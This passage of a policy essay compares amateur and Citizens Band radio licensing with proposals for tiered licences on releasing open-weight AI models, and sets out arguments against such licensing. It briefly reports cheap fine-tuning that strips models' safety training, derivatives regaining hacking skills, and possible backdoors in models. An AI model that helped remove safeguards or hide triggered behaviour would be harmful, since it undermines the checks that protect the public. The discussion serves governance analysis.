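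Two cases from 2026 show how much enforcement depends on government agents. In the first, emergency services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, complained of interference on one of their frequencies. Agents traced it to a newly licensed amateur in Pittsburgh, whose handheld radio was retransmitting the county's channel because a relay feature was switched on. He handed over the radio, the interference stopped, and the FCC sent a warning dated 25 March (ARRL, *FCC Warns Licensee on Out-of-Band Transmissions*, 2026). No other amateurs were involved. In the second, amateurs in Los Angeles complained about an unlicensed station on 146.415 MHz. Agents located it in early March, and the FCC sent its *Notice of Unlicensed Operation* (2026) on 28 May. The operator had no amateur licence to lose, so the FCC threatened him with fines, seizure of his equipment and prison.

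The FCC's record fine against an amateur, $34,000, also involved public safety. The man fined had interfered with radio traffic directing firefighting aircraft over an Idaho wildfire in July 2021, according to ARRL's *FCC Upholds Record $34,000 Forfeiture Against Amateur Licensee*. He held an Extra licence, the highest class.

A 2022 dissertation by J. Stephanie Rose, cited by Bustamante and colleagues, found that only 0.1% of the FCC Enforcement Bureau's actions concerned amateur radio. Amateurs may obey the rules and settle most problems themselves, or violations may be common but ignored by the FCC. Amateurs do have to compete with wealthy commercial interests for the FCC's attention, and the committee's account of the years before 1998 describes few cases alongside growing abuse. To distinguish compliance from neglect, someone would have to regularly sample transmissions and count how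 many broke a rule, because neither the enforcement share nor ARRL's notices show how common violations are.

### Ostrom's conditions for self-government

Elinor Ostrom, who won the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics, studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. Many economists had expected people who share a limited resource to ruin it unless a government or private owner took control. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she identified eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to share. Bustamante and colleagues group the features differently, so some of the matches below are inferred from the details of amateur radio.

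| Ostrom's condition | Counterpart in amateur radio |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Amateur bands, examinations and a public list of licences |
| Rules that suit local circumstances | Regional band plans and repeater coordination |
| A say for users in changing the rules | Public comment on FCC proposals; band plans that amateurs write |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Other operators and Volunteer Monitors |
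| Graduated sanctions, which start mild and grow | Advisory notice, warning, fine, loss of licence |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Local clubs and repeater coordinators |
| Outside recognition of the users' right to organise | The 1982 law; the FCC's reliance on voluntary plans |
| Several layers of organisation, for larger resources | Clubs, ARRL, the FCC and international bodies |

Amateurs take part in rulemaking. When the FCC proposed to drop the Morse code test for the Extra class, a change that Bustamante and colleagues date to 2006, it received more than 3,500 comments. Many amateurs saw the test as part of what made someone a member. Amateurs can also settle disputes locally. New England's repeater council, for example, takes a formal complaint, investigates it, hears the other side and leaves the decision to an interference committee. The case goes to ARRL's volunteers or the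 FCC only if that process fails.

Amateur radio's sanctions are less like those of Ostrom's most durable communities, which could usually impose small penalties themselves. Amateurs can impose mild sanctions. A club can expel a member or close its repeater to someone, but it cannot take that person off the air. Any sanction with legal force depends on an agency that has few agents and other priorities.

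Bustamante and colleagues show that amateur radio has many features that Ostrom's theory associates with success, but not that these features cause good behaviour. Their study covers one service in one country and does not measure how often operators break the rules. They also acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened under a different system. Amateurs may behave well because the hobby attracts people who like technical rules, or because nobody can make much money on the bands. Comparing amateur radio with a radio service that lacked some of the same features would help. Bustamante and colleagues suggest Citizens Band radio but do not study it.

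### Citizens Band, the licence that failed

Citizens Band (CB) was meant for short-distance personal and business messages. In 1958 the FCC moved it to frequencies that suited cheap equipment. Applicants took no examination but declared that they had read the rules and would obey them, as the FCC's *How to Use CB Radio* (1967) reminded new users.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, investigated Citizens Band (CB) radio in 1975. The number of licences had risen from 1.1 million to 1.5 million in six months, according to GAO's *Actions Taken or Needed to Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975). These licences covered almost six million transmitters sharing 23 channels. FCC staff spent an average of two minutes on each application. A five-year licence cost $4, less than the $5.35 price of a printed copy of the rules. By 1976 applications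 were coming in at about 600,000 a month (Detroit News' *C B Radio*, 1976). AP's *CB Radio Guide* (1977) gives the number of sets in use as 20 million.

The FCC called violations on CB "rampant". In the 1975 financial year it received 31,000 complaints about CB, more than half of all its complaints about radio interference. Of the 9,600 violations it cited the previous year, a quarter were failures to give a call sign, as many users preferred names such as Silver Fox and Bootlegger. Many more violations went uncited because the FCC often could not tell who was responsible. GAO asked business users whose licences were about to expire how many of their calls got through at the first attempt, and 62% of those who answered said half or fewer.

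Enforcement made little difference. The FCC planned 13 travelling teams to find violators but could afford only four, and on the operations GAO observed, finding one person took up to an hour. From 1972 to 1974 the agency imposed $488,000 in fines but collected only about $106,000, partly because it routinely cut $100 fines to $25. Government lawyers were reluctant to sue over such small amounts. By law, the FCC could fine only licensed operators, so unlicensed violators normally got a warning letter for offences that could get a licensed operator fined. Nearly 57% of the operators in the CB-equipped trucks that inspectors checked had no licence.

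The FCC relaxed its CB rules in 1975 by removing hobby talk from the list of prohibited uses, but it also restricted amplifiers that boosted CB sets beyond their legal power. In 1983 it dropped the individual licence requirement for people using approved CB sets. Congress had authorised this in the Communications Amendments Act of 1982, which also gave amateur volunteers their official role.

### Which difference mattered

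CB differed from amateur radio in so many ways that we cannot isolate one cause of its failure, though the evidence supports some explanations more than others.

Ignorance of the rules, which an examination might have reduced, explains only part of what happened. GAO thought that free copies of simplified rules would help, but the duty to give a call sign was already easy to understand, and a trucker who warned others about police radar under a false name had good reason to stay unidentified. The Idaho case shows that examinations have not prevented deliberate abuse on the amateur bands. They probably matter more indirectly, by keeping out people who only want a convenient gadget and by making holders more reluctant to lose a licence they had to study for. The FCC had little to threaten people with when a licence cost $4 and many did without one.

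The large number of users clearly made CB's problems worse. In 1975 CB had about twice as many licences as amateur radio has now, with only 23 channels, and the problems were greatest in large cities. But people began disregarding the rules before the boom. The FCC banned nonessential conversation in 1965 but struggled to enforce the ban, and violations increased even though CB grew only moderately in the late 1960s.

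That history suggests that the rules didn't match what people wanted. Many CB users bought a radio to chat, which the rules forbade, whereas amateurs may chat as much as they like. Ostrom's conditions would predict trouble when rules don't suit the users and the users have little part in writing them. CB did have clubs, and GAO saw their influence over members as a promising way to improve compliance, but the FCC had no programme to use it.

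Anonymity made the trouble hard to correct. A user who gave a call sign could receive a letter the next week, but finding a user known only as "Silver Fox" took a team with special equipment. The FCC considered making every CB transmitter identify itself automatically, but expected it to take six to eight years for most sets to have the feature. Some owners would also have altered their radios to defeat it.

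Neighbours also need to be able to hear and deal with one another. In August 2026 the FCC cited a man in Georgia for linking nearly two dozen repeaters through the internet on the General Mobile Radio Service, a personal radio service that requires a licence but no examination. The links tied up scarce channels over a wide area. ARRL's *FCC Cites GMRS Licensee for Illegal Linked Repeater Network* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that the service works only when local users can hear each other and cooperate. The man also held an amateur licence, and amateurs are allowed to link repeaters.

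Anonymity and unsuitable rules therefore explain CB radio's failure better than the lack of an examination does on its own. A government could easily require a similar examination for people who publish AI models. It would find it harder to give them, and everyone who alters their models, a public identity they want to protect and rules they think are worth following.

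## The case for tiered licences and shared norms

A licensing system could give publishers of AI models a public identity worth protecting and a reason to respect the rules, both of which most Citizens Band users lacked. Nobody has published a complete plan for graded release licences and shared norms, but several proposals supply parts of one.

The first argument for a licence is that nobody can recall published weights, so any check on the model itself has to come before publication. How strict the check should be depends on what the model can do. A single standard would be either far too strict for a model that sorts email or too lax to stop one that writes attack software.

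At present each developer decides for itself what to release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives an example from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so R1 may not have been as dangerous, but Anthropic's caution did not limit what DeepSeek could publish. A shared licence would put both models through the same test.

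A licence could also protect open publication, much as the Radio Act of 1912 let American amateurs transmit legally within limits. The Chinese developers whom Washington threatened with blacklisting in 2026 had no test they could pass to avoid it.

### Openness in proportion to safety

Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose opening a model only as far as its developer can show is safe. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set risk thresholds and publish their test methods. A developer might present a safety case, a structured argument that supports precise claims about a model with evidence. Specialists in fields such as chemical weapons would help the institutes work out how someone could misuse a model.

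Most models would remain free to download. If a model exceeded the thresholds but had clear scientific value, its developer could give the weights only to credentialed researchers, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Other researchers could work in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can use the model without holding its weights. If none of these routes was safe, the developer would keep the model private.

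*Beyond the Binary* has no numbered tiers or cut-offs and leaves the thresholds to the institutes. Until the institutes set them, a publisher would have no figure to comply with, just as the amateurs who got FCC letters about wide signals had none.

### Three tiers and four ratings

Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) defines its tiers more fully. The scheme mainly governs who may obtain a model.

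| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning | Education, training and AI literacy | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Open |
| 2. Exploration | Research, development and experiments | Broad at the lower end; registered and identified users at the upper end | Open or restricted, depending on capability |
| 3. Frontier | The most capable systems and the most consequential work | Vetted organisations, with full records of use | Not public |

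An assessor would rate each system from 1 to 3 on capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field of use (D), and declared purpose and demonstrated safety (S). The highest rating decides the tier:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

A system rated 2, 3, 1 and 2 therefore belongs in Tier 3, although its average is 2. A developer cannot offset a dangerous level of autonomy with safer ratings elsewhere, or lower the tier by calling the product educational.

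Toh and Jain would assess capability by taking the amount of computing used in training as a rough minimum and adding benchmark scores. Tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, would matter most in deciding between Tiers 2 and 3. Their autonomy scale runs from level 0, a system that only answers prompts, to level 4, one that can acquire resources or change how it is deployed. A system at level 3 or 4 would be more likely to be placed in Tier 3.

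The autonomy of an open-weight model is hard to rate because how independently it acts depends partly on the software around it, which a downloader can add later. An assessor would have to consider what downloaders could build, which would probably put many of the strongest open-weight models in Tier 3.

The safety rating depends partly on whether a model's safeguards survive training meant to remove them. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing, so few current open-weight models seem likely to pass this test. A model without enough evidence of safety would get the narrowest access its tier allows, or move up a tier until its developer supplied the evidence.

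Toh and Jain propose that an independent evaluation body certify the tiers. An international standards body would publish the criteria, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols.

Toh and Jain also state the principle mathematically. Let X be the breadth of access, from 0 (no access) to 1 (anonymous download by anyone). The rule is X ≤ B(C, A, D, S), where the limit B never rises as capability, autonomy or the stakes rise, and never falls as demonstrated safety improves. B reaches zero at a maximum capability, above which nobody should build a system. But they do not estimate B, so the formula cannot be used to determine how widely a particular model may be released.

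The top amateur licence, Amateur Extra, gives access to every amateur frequency, but none of their MAIAM grades would let a company publish a Tier 3 model's weights. They acknowledge that this restriction concentrates capability in fewer hands, that weights leak and that some developers will publish anyway. They expect tiers to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more costly, but not to end it.

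### China's open releases and draft export controls

China's government supports open weights for strategic reasons. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes the policy as partly a response to a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% as much as the United States. Publishing weights lets developers abroad improve Chinese models and Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to those models. It also lets the government, banks and the armed forces run models offline on classified data, and it wins users in developing countries.

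Companies also have commercial reasons to release weights. A director at Z.ai said that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's hosted service, so Z.ai had to release its models openly to enter that market. But ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen 3 Max.

State support may be conditional. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing has not settled how to balance these aims. The government could have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3, so Webster infers that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. He thinks better hacking abilities are more likely to change their minds than fear of political dissent.

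Chinese scholars have also proposed tiers. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that publishers of basic models should only have to file with a regulator. Frontier technology would undergo a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would generally not publish technology central to national security. Cheung and Wang also describe a proposal by Huang Li for a list of models that nobody may publish, including those that could help make biological or chemical weapons.

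These ideas had not become law by August, but on 16 October two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need a licence to export restricted technologies, such as AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, and could not export prohibited ones, such as AI that generates and mutates malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or core government work.

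Xie and Huang (2026), reporting for the state news agency Xinhua, quoted the ministry as promising that companies that open-source AI technology would get automatic licences under the draft and could export almost as soon as they filed. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, or foreign customers' use of a Chinese model through a website or app. For most open-weight publishers, the licence would therefore work more like a registration.

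Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies while the final rules are pending. On 22 October, an account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

The commerce ministry also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, according to Ifeng's transcript of the ministry's answers to reporters (2026). Any tier system needs such a rule, because a frontier model soon becomes an ordinary one. But China's draft is weaker evidence for tiers based on public safety. It sorts technologies partly by their value to the state, and its ban on exporting models trained on sensitive data would protect secrets whether or not the models were dangerous.

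### Licensing people and vetting users

None of these schemes tests anyone's competence. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma proposes doing so by requiring engineers to hold a professional licence to build commercial AI products, much as doctors need one to practise. The profession would write technical standards for different fields and discipline its own members. Sharma argues that engineers now answer to companies that put profit first, and that a professional duty would give them more control over how they design systems.

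A licence like this could give an engineer grounds to refuse to sign off a release, since the employer could not easily bring in someone unqualified instead. It would also reverse the approach of amateur radio, which licenses people who are not allowed to be paid for operating. An unpaid hobbyist who strips the safeguards from a model and uploads it would presumably not need Sharma's licence.

Vetted access applies a similar idea to users. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes two versions of the same model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Such access could have helped Hugging Face's staff analyse the July break-in.

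Anthropic can cut off a Mythos customer because it keeps the weights. If a developer sent weights to vetted researchers, as Özcan and colleagues suggest, it would have to trust each of them to prevent leaks. Biomedical repositories accept a comparable risk when they share sensitive data for research, but they forbid recipients to pass it on.

### From radio licences to release licences

None of these proposals is modelled on amateur radio. The table below is an illustration of how its main parts could carry over.

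| In amateur radio | A possible counterpart for released weights |
|---|---|
| Examination | A test for the person responsible for a release, covering model evaluation, security and the ways downloaders alter models |
| Operator class | A grade of licence that limits how capable a model the holder may publish |
| Band plan | Voluntary norms on testing, documentation and advance notice for each level of capability |
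| Call sign | A digital signature that identifies the publisher, with each derivative naming its parent model |
| Frequency coordinator | An independent evaluation body that recommends how widely to release a model |
| Volunteer Monitor | Outside researchers who test published models and report problems |
| Regulator | An agency that can warn, fine, downgrade or suspend a licensed publisher |

Examinations would cost less if qualified volunteers ran them, as they do for the FCC. Volunteers probably could not replace the evaluation body, though, because testing a frontier model takes computing power and specialist staff.

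The norms would need some support in law, as band plans do. A statute could require "good release practice" without defining every part of it. Publishers and security researchers might then agree, for example, that anyone releasing a model with strong hacking abilities should give software makers a month's notice to fix flaws. As with a band plan, ignoring the norm would not be an offence in itself, but a publisher that ignored it would have to justify its decision if attacks followed.

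An evaluator's recommendation could shift responsibility, as a repeater coordinator's does. A publisher that released a model more widely than the evaluator advised could bear primary responsibility for foreseeable harm. Companies would then have a reason to seek and follow advice even where the law did not require it.

The call sign is harder to reproduce for model weights. A digital signature can show who published an unaltered file, but any change to the weights invalidates it. Anyone who modified a model would have to sign the new version and name the original model. Those with something to hide could omit the signature, as Citizens Band users did with their call signs, although a model hub could refuse unsigned files.

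Publishing weights also does not create a community that can enforce norms. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies Ostrom's conditions to AI and argues that open weights alone do not make a model a commons, meaning a resource that a defined community manages under its own rules. A developer can publish weights while keeping control of the training data, computing power and documentation. People who download the model can use it but have no say in how the developer makes the next one.

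His best example of a model closer to a commons is the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. An open scientific collaboration built it on a publicly funded supercomputer and released it with documentation and a responsible-use licence. Even so, when he assessed AI commons, he found that graduated sanctions were among their least developed features, with few penalties short of exclusion. This is a qualitative judgement based on published work, but it fits open-weight models well. Someone who downloads K3 does not join a group from which they could be excluded. Licensing publishers would give them a status that a regulator could reduce step by step.

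### Who would hold the licence

The developer, the model hub, the maker of a derivative or the end user could hold the licence. This comparison is also illustrative.

| Licence holder | What the licence could require | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests before release, a named responsible person, incident reports | Changes that others make later |
| Model hub | Checks on publishers' licences, restricted downloads, removal of files | Copies shared privately or on other sites |
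| Maker of a derivative | A basic examination, the parent model's name, new tests after major changes | Anonymous makers and private derivatives |
| End user | Proof of identity, a stated purpose, agreed terms of use | Use on private hardware |

Developers of the most capable models are the easiest to license. There are few of them, they can afford tests, and they make the decision to release the weights, which nobody can reverse. A large hub such as Hugging Face could apply the rules to thousands of smaller publishers without the regulator having to know each one. It could ask for a licence number at upload and check it, just as anyone can now check an amateur's call sign against the FCC's database.

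Derivative models need a lighter rule because so many appear on Hugging Face each day that no evaluator could fully review them all. Many are only compressed copies. A basic registration could cover routine changes, with new tests required only when someone alters a highly capable model's safeguards or adds dangerous abilities. The evaluator would have to rely partly on developers to report their changes and partly on outside researchers to catch false reports.

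Licensing every end user would be hardest to justify, since there are millions of them and most downloads are of small models. Toh and Jain would let people use Tier 1 models anonymously and introduce identity checks only as capability rises. A workable system could therefore start with large developers and hubs, register makers of significant derivatives, and vet users only for models too dangerous for general release.

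### A release near the frontier

For example, an American company that has published two small models might now want to publish one slightly weaker than the best closed models. It holds a middle-grade licence but would need the top grade. To get it, the person responsible for the company's releases would take a harder examination, and the regulator would check how the company handled problems with its earlier models.

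The company then sends the evaluation body its test results and a safety case. The evaluators rate the model 2 for capability, 2 for autonomy, 1 for its field of use, and 2 for purpose and safety. That would put it in Tier 2, where publication is possible. Next, they spend a few hundred dollars training a copy to ignore its safeguards. The altered copy can break into well-protected software, so they raise the capability rating to 3, which moves the whole model to Tier 3.

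The company can now offer the model only through its own servers, ask to share the weights with credentialed researchers, or make the model less dangerous. It reduces the model's ability to write exploits, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The evaluators repeat their attack on the new version and find much weaker hacking skills, so the capability rating returns to 2. The result might be different in China, where the draft controls could give the original version an automatic licence if officials classed its abilities as discovering software flaws, but forbid its export if they classed them as generating malicious code.

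Before publication, the company follows the voluntary norms by giving software makers a month's notice and documenting the model's known weaknesses. It signs the files, and the hub checks the company's licence before accepting them.

Three weeks later, an outside researcher finds a derivative that has regained much of the lost hacking ability. The hub removes it and tells the registered maker, who withdraws the other copies under their control. The regulator asks whether the company's tests should have revealed how easily someone could restore the ability. The company might get a warning for an honest oversight, but it could lose its top-grade licence for concealing test results.

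The penalty would apply to the company's future releases, since nobody could recover the copies already downloaded. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro only months after K3's, and a company releasing models that often would lose a lot if it had to wait a year to publish the next one.

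## The case against licensing release

The threat of losing a licence works only if the licence is valuable, but opponents of licensing argue that companies holding a valuable licence have a reason to lobby for rules that keep others from getting one. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), Tom Wheeler drew this lesson from his time as chair of the FCC from 2013 to 2017. He was responding to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had asked Congress for an agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities".

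### Protected licensees and pirate AI

The FCC oversees more than three million spectrum licences. Broadcast licences originally came with duties to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. By Wheeler's account, the industry gradually persuaded the government to weaken or drop these duties, and the licences ended up protecting their holders' businesses. Only the companies chosen for licences could broadcast, and the wealth they gained gave them the political power to defend their position.

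Wheeler's argument about monopoly fits television channels better than amateur stations. Wheeler draws the lesson from "commercial spectrum licenses" and mentions amateur radio only in a list of what the FCC licenses. A broadcaster's licence is worth money because nobody else may use the channel. Anyone who passes the examination can get an amateur licence, but it does not give them exclusive use of a frequency, and the ban on paid communication leaves little profit to defend. A release licence without a cap on the number of holders would not create the kind of monopoly Wheeler describes.

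Most holders of a release licence would be companies competing for customers, and the cost of qualifying could shut out a small firm as effectively as a cap on the number of licences. A large laboratory can pay for safety tests and specialist staff, but a university group may not be able to. Even radio amateurs, who had no money at stake, have defended barriers to entry, as many did when the FCC proposed to drop the Morse test. Supporters of licensing could reduce the problem by exempting less capable models and paying for tests from public funds.

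Wheeler also compares freely available models to pirate radio. Unlicensed broadcasters exist because a radio station is cheap and easy to set up. During his time at the FCC, the agency shut down a station in a Brooklyn attic that consisted of an ordinary laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter. He argues that freely available models make "pirate AI" just as easy, because anyone can take one and modify it without permission.

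This argument applies to amateur-style licences too, since people can ignore an open permit as easily as an exclusive one. It is even stronger for AI than for radio, because a model on a private computer gives off no signal to trace. When Wheeler wrote, free models were clearly weaker than the leading closed ones, but the gap has since narrowed to months.

Supporters can reply that a pirate needs a capable model to start from, and few organisations can train one. A licence could stop those organisations from supplying it, even if it could not reach every user. Partial enforcement can also be worthwhile, and the FCC still requires licences even though some broadcasters evade them. But this reply fails if a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. The piracy argument therefore depends on whether other countries adopt similar rules and how much private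 use anyone can detect.

### Falling costs and a licence to build

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against requiring a licence to build advanced models, which would restrict developers more than a licence to publish them. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (AI as Normal Technology, 2023), they argued that malicious developers would train models without a licence, so governments would have to monitor data centres for large training runs.

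Narayanan and Kapoor expected licensing to get harder to enforce as training became cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. Falcon, one of the most capable open models in 2023, was trained on 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At $1.44 an hour per chip, the low end of Amazon's cloud prices, that comes to roughly $800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that licensing could work for a few years at most, until so many people could afford to train such models that no one could police them.

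Critics of licensing thought it would create new risks by concentrating the industry. If thousands of apps rely on one model, a flaw in it can make them all vulnerable. If many employers use the same model to screen applicants, a person it wrongly rejects may be turned away by all of them. The few licensed companies would also gain influence over public opinion and AI policy.

A release licence avoids part of the enforcement problem, because a regulator can learn that someone has published a model without searching data centres. Frontier training also remains expensive, and only a few companies publish the strongest open weights. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of danger keeps falling. *The Open Weight Paradox* gives an example of a limit quickly becoming outdated. In May 2025 the Commerce Department began withdrawing its export controls on model weights, and open models have since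 passed the level of capability those controls tried to restrict.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that people could keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the institute published in May 2026, calls for governments to invest instead in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could pay people who report software flaws, help hospitals and schools test their systems, and screen orders for synthetic biology materials. These measures would help whether an attacker used an open model, a closed one or none.

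Kapoor and Narayanan set a higher bar for interventions that act before any harm has occurred, burden people other than the wrongdoers, or bypass normal lawmaking. A release licence would do the first two even if Congress enacted it. They also fear that restrictions would escalate. Because open models are only months behind closed ones, a government determined to stop capabilities from spreading would have to restrict open weights and eventually even paid access to closed models. As a warning, they cite the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, a technology that went on to make online banking and shopping possible. Court rulings and executive action later undid those restrictions.

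Some opponents of licensing accept certain checks before release, such as voluntary government evaluations, which could give defenders time to prepare for new capabilities if done well. The policy researcher Helen Toner also opposes trying to stop the spread of AI, but she criticises opponents who end their argument there. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* describes the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available as an "adaptation buffer", which society can use to strengthen its defences.

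A licence could lengthen that buffer, or at least guarantee that defenders get some warning. If it added only a few months, supporters would have to show that the extra time justified a permanent licensing system. Opponents would have to show that governments will use the time they already have, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the American government's record on resilience is poor.

### Regulating use instead of models

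Many opponents of licensing would regulate how people use a model rather than its release. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), advocates of this approach want developers to be free to experiment without licences and detailed technical standards. Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an early example, favoured the European Union's plan to regulate high-risk applications because this would focus on real harms and could make the people most responsible directly liable. Howard also supported disclosure rules so that users would know enough about a model to use it properly.

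In August 2026 the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for companies that sell software to businesses, summed up the approach as "Tie responsibility to conduct, not release". BSA's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026) argues that responsibility should depend on how an organisation deploys and governs a system. Under this approach, a bank that let a model make discriminatory lending decisions would be responsible whether it had downloaded the weights or rented access.

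In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) argues that much of the responsibility should fall on firms that run models on their own servers for customers. He calls these firms the likely "least-cost avoiders", an economist's term for whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. They can see how customers pay, what customers ask and whether many accounts behave alike. He cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Better account security could have stopped this without restricting published weights.

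A provider can monitor only people who use its servers. Someone who runs a downloaded model to write malware has no provider and is already breaking the law. Rules on how hospitals and banks use AI would not stop that person, and prosecution would come after the damage. Use-based regulation suits identifiable organisations, but how well it deals with anonymous misuse depends on how often investigators can find the person and connect the harm to the model.

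The same reasoning can support rules on release. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* divides responsibility for a harm among those who could have prevented it. A product builder controls what data and tools the system can reach, while a model repository controls its security checks and access restrictions. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. If responsibility follows control, the developer should also answer for releasing the model.

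Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers as organisations instead of regulating particular models or uses. This would spare small publishers. It would also fit a company licence better than Wheeler's or Stout's proposals do, because a regulator could judge how a developer manages risk across all its releases.

### Competition, cost and security in 2026

The open letter of 24 July 2026, hosted by Microsoft, brought many of these arguments together. More than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights let organisations choose a cheaper model for simple work, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. The letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and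 distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace.

Open-weight models can save their users a lot of money. In the Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, a startup founder describes cutting a personal AI bill from $800 a month to nothing. Lindy, which makes an AI assistant, replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with DeepSeek V4 Flash. A tiered licence might exempt many such models, so its effect on prices would depend on where the government set the threshold and how quickly the threshold rose.

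The letter argues that security defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that Hugging Face staff investigated the July break-in there with Nvidia's compressed version of GLM 5.2. A rule requiring a full review of every derivative could have kept them from using it. Academic researchers have a similar worry. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

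Anthropic did not sign the letter, as Willison noted in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He opposed a ban and agreed that open weights help competition and give customers more control. But he wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt. He did not say what would happen to a model that failed, but if failure blocked publication, the test would in effect be a licence.

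Amodei also questioned whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. Software companies can often fix a flaw much faster. The balance probably differs between fields, so evidence that open models help with cybersecurity does not show that they are safe in biology. Inspecting weights has limits too. Senator Cotton's office warned that Chinese models may contain backdoors (hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger) and that audits provide only limited assurance.

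The strategic argument is that American restrictions would help China. Brookings compares a ban on Chinese models to high US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices and slowed innovation at home while Chinese makers gained ground elsewhere. It also warns that domestic rules that penalise open models would give other countries the lead in them. In July The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* argued that the United States had in effect begun licensing releases when it restricted Anthropic's Fable. The order at first covered only non-Americans, but Anthropic decided it could comply only by blocking everyone. Chinese open models were months behind at the time.

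The Fable order shows how bluntly officials can use such a power, though a law with published tests and deadlines would be more predictable. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) raises the opposite objection, that the government's voluntary review apparently leaves out open models. Supporters can also appeal to publishers' self-interest. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that a single misuse "could end openness altogether" and recommends clear thresholds for open release.

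Many participants stand to gain from the policy they favour. AI News' *Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, others back open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia, IBM and Dell sell more computing and services when customers can run more models themselves. In 2024 Brookings listed three of the letter's signatories, Google, Meta and Microsoft, among its donors, though it said that donations did not influence Wheeler's findings. On the other side, Axios notes that stricter scrutiny of open models would benefit closed-model companies. The Next Web adds that Anthropic has a direct commercial grievance over the alleged copying of Fable. OpenAI signed the letter but has warned officials about the risks of powerful open models.

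The members of the Business Software Alliance (BSA) include OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'*. On 2 December 2026, BSA again urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs and benefits across industries (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). But in July, BSA (2026) had told a Senate committee that it supported narrow safeguards for frontier models that pose national security risks. Its position is therefore compatible with some rules on the most capable models, including open ones.

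### Band plans without licences

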